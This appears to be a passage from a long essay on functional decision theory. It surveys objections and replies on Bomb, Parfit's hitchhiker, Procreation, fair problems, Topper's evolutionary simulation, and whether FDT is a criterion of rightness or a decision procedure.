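A more serious difficulty is that many people already reject Guaranteed Payoffs in other cases. Stuart Armstrong, who also writes about decision theory on LessWrong, pointed out that Parfit's hitchhiker violates the principle when she pays, since she is already safe in the city. Other readers added that someone who always followed it could never make a credible promise that she would later have no reason to keep. MacAskill accepts this consequence. He thinks it can be good to be the sort of person who pays, even though paying is irrational. But anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay can't appeal to Guaranteed Payoffs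 against FDT.

Vaniver, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, described a bet in which a good predictor offers you two-to-one odds on a fair coin toss. If you lose, you can pay or back out. If you win, the predictor pays only if it predicts that you would have paid after losing. With $100 at stake, someone who would pay can expect 0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100 = $50. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs always backs out after losing, so she never wins anything.

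Another reader's example needs no predictor. Suppose you care about honesty and don't want people to be able to tell whether you have committed a crime. If you refuse to answer only when you are guilty, people can infer your guilt from your silence. So you have a reason to refuse even when you are innocent, although saying you are innocent would be better for you on that occasion. But in real life, people will remember your silence the next time they question you, so CDT can also recommend refusing.

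A case from the comments on Schwarz's blog makes the principle look better. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog. She would have paid him only $10, but she has read about FDT and worked out that it would tell him to give back $9 if she asked. On Friday she asks for the $9, though she can't make him pay. FDT recommends paying, because that leaves Fred with $11, and if he were the kind of person who refused, he would have only $10. Yet he has $20 in his wallet and can keep it all. The reader who invented the case asked whether Fred is supposed to hallucinate a different sum of money while he considers refusing.

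### How an agent comes to face the bomb

Abram Demski had commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, and replied at length when it appeared. Demski argued that anyone who states a decision problem should have a definite idea of how agents get into it (the problem's "construction"). The construction determines how likely each outcome is, and we should judge agents by how well they do given those probabilities. MacAskill's description implies a construction because it includes the predictor's error rate, and at that rate, people who would take Left do better.

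On this view, a person who burns is like a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost. Vaniver compared MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), by the LessWrong contributor Heighn, also emphasises that someone whose theory recommends Left will almost never find a bomb there.

These comparisons leave out the fact that the person looking at the bomb can still save herself. The gambler has already lost, and the passengers can't get off the plane. She is more like a passenger who sees an engine catch fire at the gate, while the door is still open, and stays in her seat because the airline gave her a discount for being the kind of person who would stay.

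Demski identified a real difference between the theories. Suppose someone finds a box with a bomb in it and another that costs $100, and nobody has predicted anything. This is the same problem as Bomb under CDT and EDT, but a completely different one under FDT, which recommends paying the $100. Schwarz had written, when discussing blackmail, that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it. Someone who agrees will see no reason to treat the two problems differently.

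MacAskill also argued against judging choices by the agent's prior. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He thought the prior would favour avocado, although you should obviously choose hummus.

Demski replied that the prior is for judging policies, and that the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to like. For example, say that you started out 70% confident that you would prefer avocado, and that your favourite is worth 10 to you and the other sandwich 6. The possible policies are worth:

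Always avocado: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8

Always hummus: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2

Whichever you like better: 10

Under the third policy, you eat hummus once you know that you prefer it. This answers the objection about sandwiches, but the bomb is different because someone has predicted how you would respond to it, so what you would do on seeing a bomb affects how likely you are to see one. Your sandwich preference doesn't depend on what you would do after tasting them.

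### Whether you might be the simulation

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory (UDT), argued that UDT's advice depends on what the simulated version of you sees, which MacAskill didn't specify. If the simulation sees no bomb, the predictor learns only what you do when Left looks safe. You would take Left, so if you find a bomb there, she has made a mistake. What you would do on seeing a bomb had no effect on her prediction, so UDT's advice is to take Right, the same as everyone else's.

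If the simulation sees a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. Armstrong thought that in this case you should take Left, because you are almost certainly the simulation. If you are someone who takes Left, the simulated you sees a bomb every time the predictor runs the simulation, but the real you finds one only once in a trillion trillion times. If you count each experience equally, the chance that you are the real one is about one in a trillion trillion. But Armstrong thought you should take Right if the predictor hadn't used a simulation and you knew she had predicted Right.

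Dai saw a problem with this defence. Suppose you care only about yourself, whether you are the simulation or the real person. If you are the simulation, you will stop existing as soon as you choose, so your choice makes no difference to you. If you are real, taking Left will kill you. You should therefore take Right, however likely you are to be the simulation. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it requires an agent to rank whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Dai concluded that the Bomb argument succeeds against UDT as a theory for humans, who plausibly have such values. Someone building an AI needn't give it those values.

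Another reader objected that even a selfish person would want to bind herself, before she opened her eyes, to take Left. Dai agreed but pointed out that she hadn't bound herself, and he didn't know how to show that she would then be wrong to take Right.

Heighn returned to the subject in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), which denies that a follower of FDT takes Left knowing that she will burn. Heighn compares Bomb to a case called Identical Rooms. Omega tosses a fair coin to decide which of two identical rooms to put you to sleep in. You wake up not knowing which room you are in, and Omega offers you a box. It contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, so you should take it. Heighn thinks it makes no sense to ask whether you should take it if the coin landed tails,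 because you have no way of knowing that it did. According to Heighn, MacAskill makes the same mistake when he asks what to do given that the bomb is real.

This works only if the simulation is just like the real thing. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so you know that you are real because you are conscious. Heighn's essay implies a reply, which is that the predictor can be as accurate as MacAskill says only if this knowledge makes no difference to what you do. Otherwise the simulation would no longer be a reliable guide to your choice. But even if you are that predictable, it doesn't follow that you would be right to ignore what you know. Bentham's Bulldog also argues, much as Dai had, that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care what happens to the real person.

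One of Heighn's readers suggested avoiding the problem more easily by supposing that the predictor carefully analyses your brain instead of running a simulation. FDT still seems to recommend Left, since the prediction still depends on your decision function, but you no longer have any particular reason to think you might be a simulation. The defence therefore applies only to some versions of Bomb. Where it does apply, it can also lead a follower of CDT to take Left. If she cares about the real person and already expects to take Left, she will conclude that she is almost certainly the simulation, in which case taking Left will keep a bomb away from the real person.

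### Repairing the note

The predictor's note causes another problem. A reader of Heighn's 2025 essay pointed out that you might find no note, a note predicting Left, or a note predicting Right. You need a response to each, so you have eight possible policies instead of two. One of them is to do the opposite of whatever the note predicts, which would make every honest note's prediction false. A predictor who is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times could hardly ever leave you an honest note if you had that policy.

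If the predictor hardly ever leaves notes, she is mostly predicting what you do without one. Your best policy is then to take Left when you find no note, and Right when a note warns you of a bomb. The reader concluded that MacAskill had misapplied FDT, and that FDT recommends Right under almost every way of filling in the details.

The objection is correct, but the case is easy to repair. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes a cleaner version called Bomb*. Both boxes are transparent and there is no note. The predictor forecast only what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left, so you can't make the prediction false by defying it, just as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. If he predicted you would take Right, he put a bomb in Left. Otherwise he left it empty. Instead of costing $100, taking Right sets off a glitter bomb that takes hours to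 clean up. FDT clearly recommends Left here, so its defenders can't dismiss the case as incoherent.

They can still say that nobody could be as sure of the predictor as the case requires. The reader who worked through the eight policies added that if you are even slightly unsure of the set-up, you should nearly always take Right. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the predictor is really wrong 1% of the time. The Left policy then carries about a one in 100,000 risk of burning to death, and FDT will recommend Right if you consider burning to death worse than losing $10 million. A real person who followed FDT would therefore almost certainly pay the $100, though philosophers are entitled to stipulate that she trusts the predictor completely.

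### Procreation

In Bomb, someone who would take Left has better prospects before the prediction than someone who wouldn't. In Schwarz's case Procreation, following FDT doesn't seem to bring even that advantage. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know they would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there would be a significant chance that you wouldn't exist. You would rather exist and be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children.

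The stakes determine how strong the connection with your father has to be. Suppose a childless life is worth 10 to you, a miserable life with children 2, and not existing 0. Let q be the probability that your father's choice depended on the same output as yours, and assume that if it didn't, he would have had you anyway.

Have children: 2

Don't have children: 10 × (1 − q)

FDT recommends having children if q exceeds 80%. CDT recommends against it whatever q is, since nothing you do now can affect whether you were born. Schwarz concluded that FDT's followers have much worse lives in this situation than CDT's, and could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better.

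One of Schwarz's readers objected that the comparison is unfair because staying childless leads to a good life for a follower of CDT but means never having been born for a follower of FDT. The objection uses FDT's way of evaluating the choice, which is what Schwarz is questioning. Both people already exist, and either of them can stay childless and have a good life.

Another reader doubted that your father could have faced the same choice. Your reason for having children is that your existence depends on your father's decision. If his existence didn't depend on his father's decision in the same way, FDT would have told him not to have you. If it did, the same question arises about your grandfather and every ancestor before him. An earlier commenter had argued that some first ancestor must have had no such reason, so the line could never have begun.

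Schwarz replied that the example requires only that you have *reason to believe* your father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT can handle such a belief without paradox. This fairly answers the charge that the case is impossible. But if you suspect that your father's situation differed from yours, you also have to decide whether changing FDT's output for your situation would change its output for his. Schwarz had complained that Yudkowsky and Soares gave no way to settle such questions, so it is hard to be sure that FDT recommends having children.

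### The exchange of June 2026

The June 2026 essay by Bentham's Bulldog revived discussion of these arguments. Bentham's Bulldog first argues that FDT has no real content, since nobody can say what would follow if an algorithm returned a different output. The essay also repeats MacAskill's and Schwarz's arguments and adds a new puzzle about the prisoner's dilemma. In it, the other player is psychologically identical to you until the game begins, and then defects. If you defect too, you were both running the same algorithm, so you should have cooperated. If you cooperate, you were running different algorithms, so you should have defected. The puzzle is less troubling for an agent who doesn't know what the other player will do, because she can base her choice on how likely their choices are to match.

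The essay's second charge is that the advice people attribute to FDT is often absurd. Its main example is Bomb, but it adds another. A predictor puts everyone in the world into a deep sleep. It then simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. It wakes you only if it predicts that you would, and it is right 99.9% of the time. Waking up is very good for you. Let W be its value and L the harm of losing the leg.

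Would cut off the leg: 0.999 × (W − L)

Would not: 0.001 × W

The first policy is better as long as waking is worth even slightly more than the leg, so under FDT you should cut the leg off. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, because after thirty years awake you can't make it any more likely that you woke up.

This case is harder for FDT's defenders than Bomb in one way. In Bomb, they can say that people who would take Left hardly ever see a bomb, but here 99.9% of the people who would cut off a leg wake up and have to do it. The case is easier for them in another way, because most people who lose a leg gain thirty years of life from their policy, while the person who burns in Bomb gains nothing from hers. Those who gain the thirty years are like Parfit's hitchhiker, except that they give up a leg rather than $1,000.

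*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) soon appeared on LessWrong as an answer. It argues that FDT gives the right answers and leaves the question of whether FDT is well defined to specialists. It takes up another of the essay's examples, a form of Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon rewards people who would take *both* boxes in the original problem. It doesn't discuss Bomb or the leg.

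According to the answer, FDT does badly there only if the demon deceives the simulated agent about which problem she is in. If she knows that a demon may be simulating her for this purpose, she can choose for the simulation and the real situation together. The four combinations pay:

| | Takes one box in reality | Takes both boxes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box in the simulation | $0 | $1,000 |
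| Takes both boxes in the simulation | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

She takes both boxes each time and gets $1,001,000.

If demons may deceive the simulated agent, any theory can lose. In a mirror-image problem called Newcomb's Apology, someone fills the box only for people who would take *one* box in the original. Followers of FDT then get $1,001,000 and followers of CDT get $1,000. The proposed answer is to give the Revenge and the Apology equal weight, so that they cancel out, and to compare the theories on problems without such tricks. This proposal is part of a longer dispute about which problems are "fair".

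The comments on the answer include a significant concession from its author. Suppose a simulated agent thinks she may be in either of two problems. One is a small Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the open box and $1,000 at stake in the closed one. The other is a Revenge in which a choice made in the small problem determines whether she gets $1 billion. FDT then tells her to take both boxes in the small problem. So she can't work out what to do in Newcomb's problem without first deciding which other problems she might be in.

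It is also unclear why the Revenge and the Apology should cancel out. Schwarz sees the Revenge as the counterpart of the original Newcomb's problem, because each gives the million to people with a particular disposition. If the Revenge and Newcomb's problem cancel out, FDT loses its best-known success. The answer ultimately relies on more familiar situations, such as Parfit's hitchhiker and an employer who hires only people she expects to work hard. Bentham's Bulldog agrees that people can benefit from having the disposition FDT recommends in such situations, but denies that this makes the act rational.

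### The premise on which they part

A reader of the answer couldn't understand how anyone could prefer an algorithm that leaves them to die in the desert. Another replied that it depends on whether one judges a single decision or a general way of deciding. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, the July 2026 essay that compared Bomb to ransomware, likewise says that critics judge the single decision ("the branch") while defenders judge the general way of deciding ("the policy").

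The underlying disagreement is about whether outcomes that an agent knows have not happened can be reasons for what she does now. MacAskill, Schwarz and Bentham's Bulldog think they can't. They hold that once she has seen the bomb, the trillion trillion cases in which Left would have been empty are irrelevant. Demski, Vaniver and Heighn think those cases still count, because the policy that leads to death in this case also saves $100 in all the others. Each side's arguments tend to assume its own answer. Guaranteed Payoffs requires an agent to consider only what will happen in the situation she is in, while the calculation from the prior gives the other cases their full weight.

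FDT's advice in Bomb, like its advice about the transparent boxes, comes from not updating on what the agent sees. The disagreement is about that, not about whether a predictor's simulation depends on the agent's decision function. The "updateful" version of FDT that MacDermott and colleagues described would advise taking Right after seeing the bomb and still advise taking one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but it would also advise Parfit's hitchhiker not to pay.

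Someone who wants the hitchhiker to pay but doesn't want anyone to burn might prefer Gauthier's rule, under which a commitment binds you only if you gain from having made it. The hitchhiker gains, so the commitment to pay is binding. The person looking at the bomb would lose her life because of her policy, so the rule lets her take Right. But the predictor can foresee this, so a follower of Gauthier's rule will nearly always find a bomb in Left and have to pay $100. She would also have to cut off her leg.

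## What it means for a decision theory to do best

People who defend FDT against cases like Bomb usually say that its followers do better than anyone else, even though its advice may look terrible in a particular case. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for FDT on this claim, which they call the argument from utility. They argue that even a parent who believes in CDT should be pleased to learn that their daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants out of life. They think it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that loving parents had to hide from their children.

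### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The argument comes from an old taunt against causal decision theorists, who end up with thousands while one-boxers get millions: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Gibbard and Harper replied in 1978 that if a good predictor pays people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich without being any less irrational. Lewis defended the same reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that the riches were "reserved for the irrational" and that two-boxers never had the option of taking a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose.

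Lewis wanted one-boxers to accept at least that a good predictor can enrich irrational people, whatever irrationality turns out to be, but he found that they don't have to. He took one-boxers to be followers of EDT, and imagined a predictor who leaves a million only for people he expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. Suppose that choice is taking one box. Taking one box is then excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it. The same thing happens if the irrational choice is taking both. If EDT is indifferent, neither choice is irrational and nobody gets the million, so EDT recommends taking both boxes to get the extra $1,000. Every possibility leads to a contradiction, so there can be no such problem.

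Someone had objected that a person certain to choose rationally would expect not to find the million and would therefore take both boxes. Lewis answered that anyone already certain what she will do has stopped deliberating. He concluded that the debate was a standoff in which each side can consistently hold its own view on whether the one-boxers' wealth proves anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that FDT resolves the standoff. When only EDT's followers got the million, causal decision theorists could cite the smoking lesion as separate evidence that those followers were irrational. They can't say this about FDT, which recommends smoking, and if they simply assert that one-boxing is irrational, they assume what they need to prove. This is a good reply to Lewis, but critics have since found separate evidence against FDT in its advice to take the box with the bomb.

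### Different ways to keep score

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never settle what they mean by doing better. Sometimes they compare average winnings over many trials, and sometimes "expected" winnings, without saying when the agent forms the expectation. They also count what the agent would have received in situations she isn't in.

The ranking of decision theories depends on the measure used. The earlier transparent-box case shows this if we assume that the predictor is 99% accurate and that everyone takes the $1,000 if the second box is empty.

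| How one keeps score | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff after seeing the million | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Payoff after seeing an empty box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average over many trials, with a new prediction each time | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Expectation under the prior, if the prediction varies with the agent's policy | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |
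| Expectation under the prior, if the box has a 50% chance of being full under any policy | $501,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| Lifetime total, if agents can bind themselves beforehand for $200 | $989,810 | $989,810 | $990,010 |
| Lifetime total, if agents can't bind themselves and someone also gives $1,000,000 to anyone who doesn't follow FDT | $1,011,000 | $1,011,000 | $990,010 |

An agent who can already see what is in the boxes never gets more money by following FDT than by following CDT. Schwarz says that CDT's followers do better whether or not the million is there. That is true if FDT's followers would leave the $1,000 even when the other box is empty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, they take the $1,000 in that case, so the two theories tie when the million is missing.

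Yudkowsky and Soares officially define "utility achieved" as what an agent would get on average if she faced the problem repeatedly. By this measure, FDT beats CDT and EDT by $979,010, provided each trial begins before the prediction. Out of 1,000 followers of each theory, about 990 of FDT's leave with $1,000,000, while about 10 of CDT's and 10 of EDT's leave with $1,001,000, the largest payout anyone gets. If every trial instead began with the million already in view, followers of CDT and EDT would get $1,000 more than FDT's each time.

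Abram Demski told MacAskill that the measure he had in mind was expected utility under the prior, which is also the sense in which UDT is optimal. MacAskill found it striking that the 2017 paper doesn't mention this. The measure isn't neutral, because using it requires deciding whether the prediction would have been different under a different policy. A causal decision theorist considering a prediction already made will say no. She gives the box the same chance of being full under either policy, so taking both has the higher expected utility. She still expects a follower of FDT to leave with about $990,000, but she doesn't think that is a reason to imitate the follower.

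How well a decision theory does over a lifetime depends on the situations the agent faces. If she knows about the transparent boxes early enough to bind herself, she can follow CDT or EDT and lose only the cost of doing so. When she can't bind herself, FDT has a larger advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who values getting fit at $1,000,000 but dislikes each gym visit as much as losing $1,000. They say that a follower of CDT never goes, because one visit neither makes her fit nor makes her go again. A follower of FDT expects to decide next week as she decides today, so she goes. But if going today makes it easier to go next week, as it does for many people, CDT can recommend going too.

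MacAskill responds to the story about the daughter by saying that the theory he hopes she follows depends on the world she lives in. If a long-dead predictor has filled some opaque boxes and MacAskill doesn't know what is in them, he hopes she follows EDT or FDT. If he knows what is in them and she doesn't, he hopes she follows CDT. Similarly, if the boxes are transparent and the million is in plain view, anyone who wants her to be as rich as possible should hope she takes the other $1,000 too.

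The measures can disagree sharply even when the averages are close. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer has a computer program that will publish a damaging secret unless the victim sends $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. The blackmailer runs the program against everyone who would pay and, by mistake, against 0.09% of those who wouldn't. People who would pay lose $1,000, and people who would refuse lose $900 on average. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even to a victim for whom the program is already running. Her policy saves $100 on average and costs her an extra $999,000 now. (Yudkowsky and Soares add that she should pay if the error rate is 0.011%. They presumably mean 0.11%, since at 0.011% people who refuse lose only $110 on average.)

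Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population than selfish followers of CDT. He prefers to compare how the theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and by that test CDT usually wins. FDT's defenders consider the situations in which CDT does better too rare to matter, but Schwarz doesn't think their rarity affects what a person should do once she is in one.

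### Which problems are fair

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, meaning those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves "in the dilemma at hand". They accept that FDT can lose in other problems. For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT or, as in Newcomb's Revenge, only to people who would take both boxes in the original problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair, as Yudkowsky had in 2008, because the predictor rewards people for taking one box whatever their reasons. They say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

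Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they can't precisely define the class of fair problems. Suppose someone pays $1,000 to anyone who presses a different button from the one pressed by a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT. The payment depends only on which button a person presses, so the problem seems to fit the definition. But Fiona always presses the same button as her copy and gets nothing, while a follower of CDT might win the $1,000. They think it would be fairer to compare her with a follower of CDT who has to press a different button from a copy of himself. They don't know how to find such a counterpart for every problem, and say they don't yet know "what optimality consists in".

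Schwarz's more basic objection concerns what "depends" means. If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often outperform FDT. Causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, since the outcome also depends on what is in the closed box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but thinks it is "tailored to FDT". MacAskill likewise says that the argument begs the question. Causal decision theorists believe that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility, so the dispute is about how to calculate expected utility correctly.

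Lewis's story about the predictor who changes sides helps to explain FDT's good record. When an agent knows that a predictor rewards a certain choice, and the prediction depends on her decision function, FDT treats the reward as a reason to make that choice. Outside contrived cases like the one with the buttons, FDT can hardly do worse than a theory that ignores the reward. Its record in these problems therefore shows that it works as its inventors intended, but not that a rational agent should base her choice on a reward she can no longer affect.

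*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends the restriction to fair problems by arguing that theories can't be compared without it. Suppose an agent is told that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, but the reverse is true. CDT, EDT and FDT all lead her to pick A. She would do better with "Bad Decision Theory", which tells her to do the opposite of whatever CDT recommends. And for every being who gives $1,000,000 to followers of CDT, we can imagine another who gives it to followers of FDT. If the two cases in each such pair get equal weight, as the essay proposes for Newcomb's Revenge and Newcomb's Apology, they cancel out and only the fair problems affect the comparison.

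This is a sensible way to compare theories when we have no other information. But we can imagine a mirror image of every problem without both being equally common. A reader of the essay pointed out that an AI, in particular, might have no good reason to trust its assumptions about which problems it will face.

### Worlds that punish FDT

Schwarz imagines a world where someone offers FDT's followers only bad options and CDT's followers excellent ones. An engineer in that world would be wise not to build an agent that follows FDT. MacAskill imagines a world where FDT's followers are burned at the stake. One of Schwarz's readers replied that Schwarz's example can't count against FDT, because no theory can protect its followers from someone who punishes them for holding it.

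The reply is correct, but it concedes that being rational can leave people worse off. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. Whatever rationality is, people in that world are better off without it, so being rational can't simply be a matter of having the disposition that pays best. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this conclusion by excluding such demons as unfair, so the argument from utility depends heavily on a definition of fairness, which they don't have.

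In practice, punishers would need to be common for FDT to do worse on average. Suppose an agent who can't commit to a choice in advance faces the transparent boxes once, and has some chance of also meeting a person who gives $1,000,000 to everyone who doesn't follow FDT. Following FDT still gives her more money on average unless that chance is above about 98%. If the punishment were being burned, a much smaller chance would be enough to make FDT worse for her.

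### An evolutionary test

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tried to settle the matter with a computer simulation in which agents with different strategies play games and reproduce according to how well they do. In each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents and removes 1%, with high scorers more likely to be copied and low scorers more likely to be removed. It also assigns a random strategy to 0.1% of the agents.

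The first game is a prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 agents, whom the program pairs at random 100 times per generation. Two cooperators get 7 points each and two defectors get 4. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. A third of the agents always defect, which is how Topper represents CDT. Another third always cooperate, and the rest follow FDT. Before choosing, each player sees a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT's followers cooperate if the signal indicates another follower of FDT, and otherwise defect. In the first generation, the average scores per game are:

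FDT: 6.8

CDT: 6.1

Always cooperate: 3.1

FDT took over the population, even when Topper started with about nine followers of CDT for every follower of FDT, though in that case only because random changes of strategy kept adding followers of FDT. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT's followers never found it worthwhile to cooperate, so they behaved like CDT's followers and did no better. They began to win when the signal was right about 65% of the time.

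The second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, and a 99% accurate predictor. A follower of FDT can expect 9,910 and a follower of CDT 1,100, so FDT spread quickly, even when everyone started out following CDT. Topper then chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random. FDT quickly dominated in three of the first six runs, and the lowest predictor accuracy among those three was 68.9%.

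In the third game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to match two-thirds of the average. At first, a third of the players guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. CDT's followers guess 23.68. FDT's followers guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average. The population eventually settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

This last result comes from an assumption about CDT, not from the theory itself. Topper assumes that each causal agent leaves the other causal agents out of her estimate of the average, arguing that CDT gives her no clear way to predict them. But a causal agent can form accurate beliefs about people who think as she does. She only denies that her own guess affects theirs, and among 10,000 players, her guess hardly affects the average anyway. If CDT's followers predicted one another correctly, they and FDT's followers would all guess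 20 in the first round, and neither group would have an advantage. Topper acknowledges that this model of CDT is "rather shallow" and calls it an approximation.

Topper left EDT out because it has known problems and is unpopular, so the simulation can't show that FDT is better than EDT. In the prisoner's dilemma, a follower of EDT who noticed that similar agents choose alike would probably cooperate with them too. None of the three games includes anyone who punishes agents for following FDT.

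The program's main limitation is that it counts average winnings over many games, with a new prediction or signal each time. Causal decision theorists already agree that FDT's followers do better by that measure when they face the transparent boxes. The simulation does add that, in the prisoner's dilemma, FDT gained an advantage even when the signals were wrong about a third of the time. People may well be able to read one another that accurately. But a real person's expression may reveal her honesty or her nerves without depending on her decision function, and then FDT would treat the signal as it treats the lesion.

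### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz accepts that cooperative agents often prosper but doesn't think they need a new decision theory. In his examples, twins who care about each other and a blackmail victim too proud to pay get similar results while following CDT. To succeed in a world like ours, he would design an agent who follows CDT and cares what happens to others. He suggests that evolution may have done much the same with us.

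Sometimes a very small change is enough. In Yudkowsky and Soares's prisoner's dilemma with a twin, each agent can gain $1,000 by defecting, which costs the other $1,000,000. Let w be the value an agent places on each dollar her twin receives, compared with a dollar of her own. If her twin cooperates, she prefers to cooperate when:

$1,000,000 + w × $1,000,000 > $1,001,000

This holds if w is greater than 0.001, and the result is the same if her twin defects. A causal agent who values her twin's dollar at more than a tenth of a cent will therefore cooperate.

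Caring about others can also lower an agent's score. In Topper's prisoner's dilemma, a causal agent who values the other player's points at more than half her own will cooperate with everybody, including people who always defect, and get the lowest score in the population, 3.1. To match FDT's 6.8, she has to care only about players she thinks are like her. This fits Schwarz's examples, which include a vengeful streak as well as concern for others, but it means the engineer has to choose the agent's feelings with some care.

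Even if Parfit's hitchhiker cares about the driver as much as herself, she is indifferent about paying, because handing over $1,000 only moves money from one person to the other. To pay, she also has to dislike breaking her word. When the boxes are transparent, nobody else is expecting the $1,000, so neither kindness nor honesty gives the agent a reason to leave it. Schwarz agrees that his causal agent would take both boxes, but says such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

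An engineer could make an agent dislike taking the $1,000, and add another dislike for each new problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares want one rule that handles every problem without such additions. Their rule, FDT, also works for agents whose goals are already fixed. Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT, but he still thinks some of the actions it would prescribe are insane.

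## Whether a person should obey the theory at the moment of choice

Suppose FDT's defenders are right that, over a lifetime, a person who expects to meet good predictors can do no better than follow FDT, and she adopts it for that reason. Later she faces a choice in which FDT recommends an act that she can see is worse for her. It isn't obvious that her reason for adopting FDT gives her any reason to perform that act.

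She may have ordinary reasons to stick to the policy. Breaking it once could make her more likely to break it again, or other people might find out and stop trusting her. CDT counts these effects too. The dispute is about cases like Bomb, in which nobody will ever predict her choices again and the only reason to take the Left box is that her policy requires it.

### What makes an act right and how to decide

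In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses the example of chess, where a player wins by checkmating the other player's king but will probably lose if she thinks about nothing else. She will do better if she follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Moral philosophers make the same distinction between a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, and a decision procedure, which is a way of choosing acts. Under utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but someone who tries to calculate this before every act may do less good than someone who is kind to her friends and almost never lies. Learning that utilitarianism is true might even make a person worse by utilitarian standards.

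MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria of rightness. Meacham also treats decision theory as an account of which acts people ought to perform, not of how they ought to reason. But Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that people who use FDT get more of what they want, which is a claim about FDT as a decision procedure. MacAskill therefore finds it odd that they present FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT. Someone could consistently believe that CDT determines which act is right and that FDT is a good way to make decisions.

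MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best procedure for making decisions. No human brain could carry out the calculations of FDT, CDT or EDT at every moment, and he says he is glad to rely on rough rules. This is true of people, but it does little to weaken the case for FDT in particular, since a defender can say that FDT explains which rough rules are worth having.

FDT could instead be an indirect criterion, under which an act is right if it conforms to the best procedure. A precedent in moral philosophy is Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, which judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they obey the best set, so an act can be right even though another would have had better results. It is hard to explain why anyone should obey the best rules when she knows that breaking them would do more good.

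FDT's defenders can deny that their theory is indirect. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish between choosing for yourself, here and now, and choosing for agents like you in situations like this one. If a person's decision is the output of a function that also runs elsewhere, FDT directly evaluates what she controls. On this view, CDT evaluates the wrong object, a single bodily movement considered apart from everything else that depends on the same output. This reply is strongest when the function actually runs elsewhere, as with a twin in the next room. In Bomb, the person also has to count cases in which Left is empty, even though she sees a bomb there.

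### One standard for acts and for people

MacAskill proposes "global expected utility theory", which he thinks keeps what is attractive about FDT. It lets us evaluate acts, characters, motives, rules or anything else, and in each case the right one is whichever maximises expected utility. He prefers the causal version, global CDT. It implies that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act, at least if the other player would use the money badly. It can also imply that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for example because other people can tell what she is like or because having cooperated before gives her more chances to do so.

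Parfit's hitchhiker then does the wrong thing when she pays, but she does it because she has the right character. MacAskill avoids Parfit's phrase "rational irrationality" because he thinks it suggests that the same act is both rational and irrational. He and Parfit differ mostly in wording, since Parfit also judged the disposition and the act separately.

The view is consistent, but it gives the hitchhiker little help at the cash machine. According to global CDT, she should be someone who pays, and she should also keep her money. She can't do both, because someone with the recommended character will pay and so do wrong. MacAskill can say that her question at the machine is about an act and that the answer is to keep the money. But the advice that could have saved her life was about her character, and she needed it earlier, when she was still in the desert.

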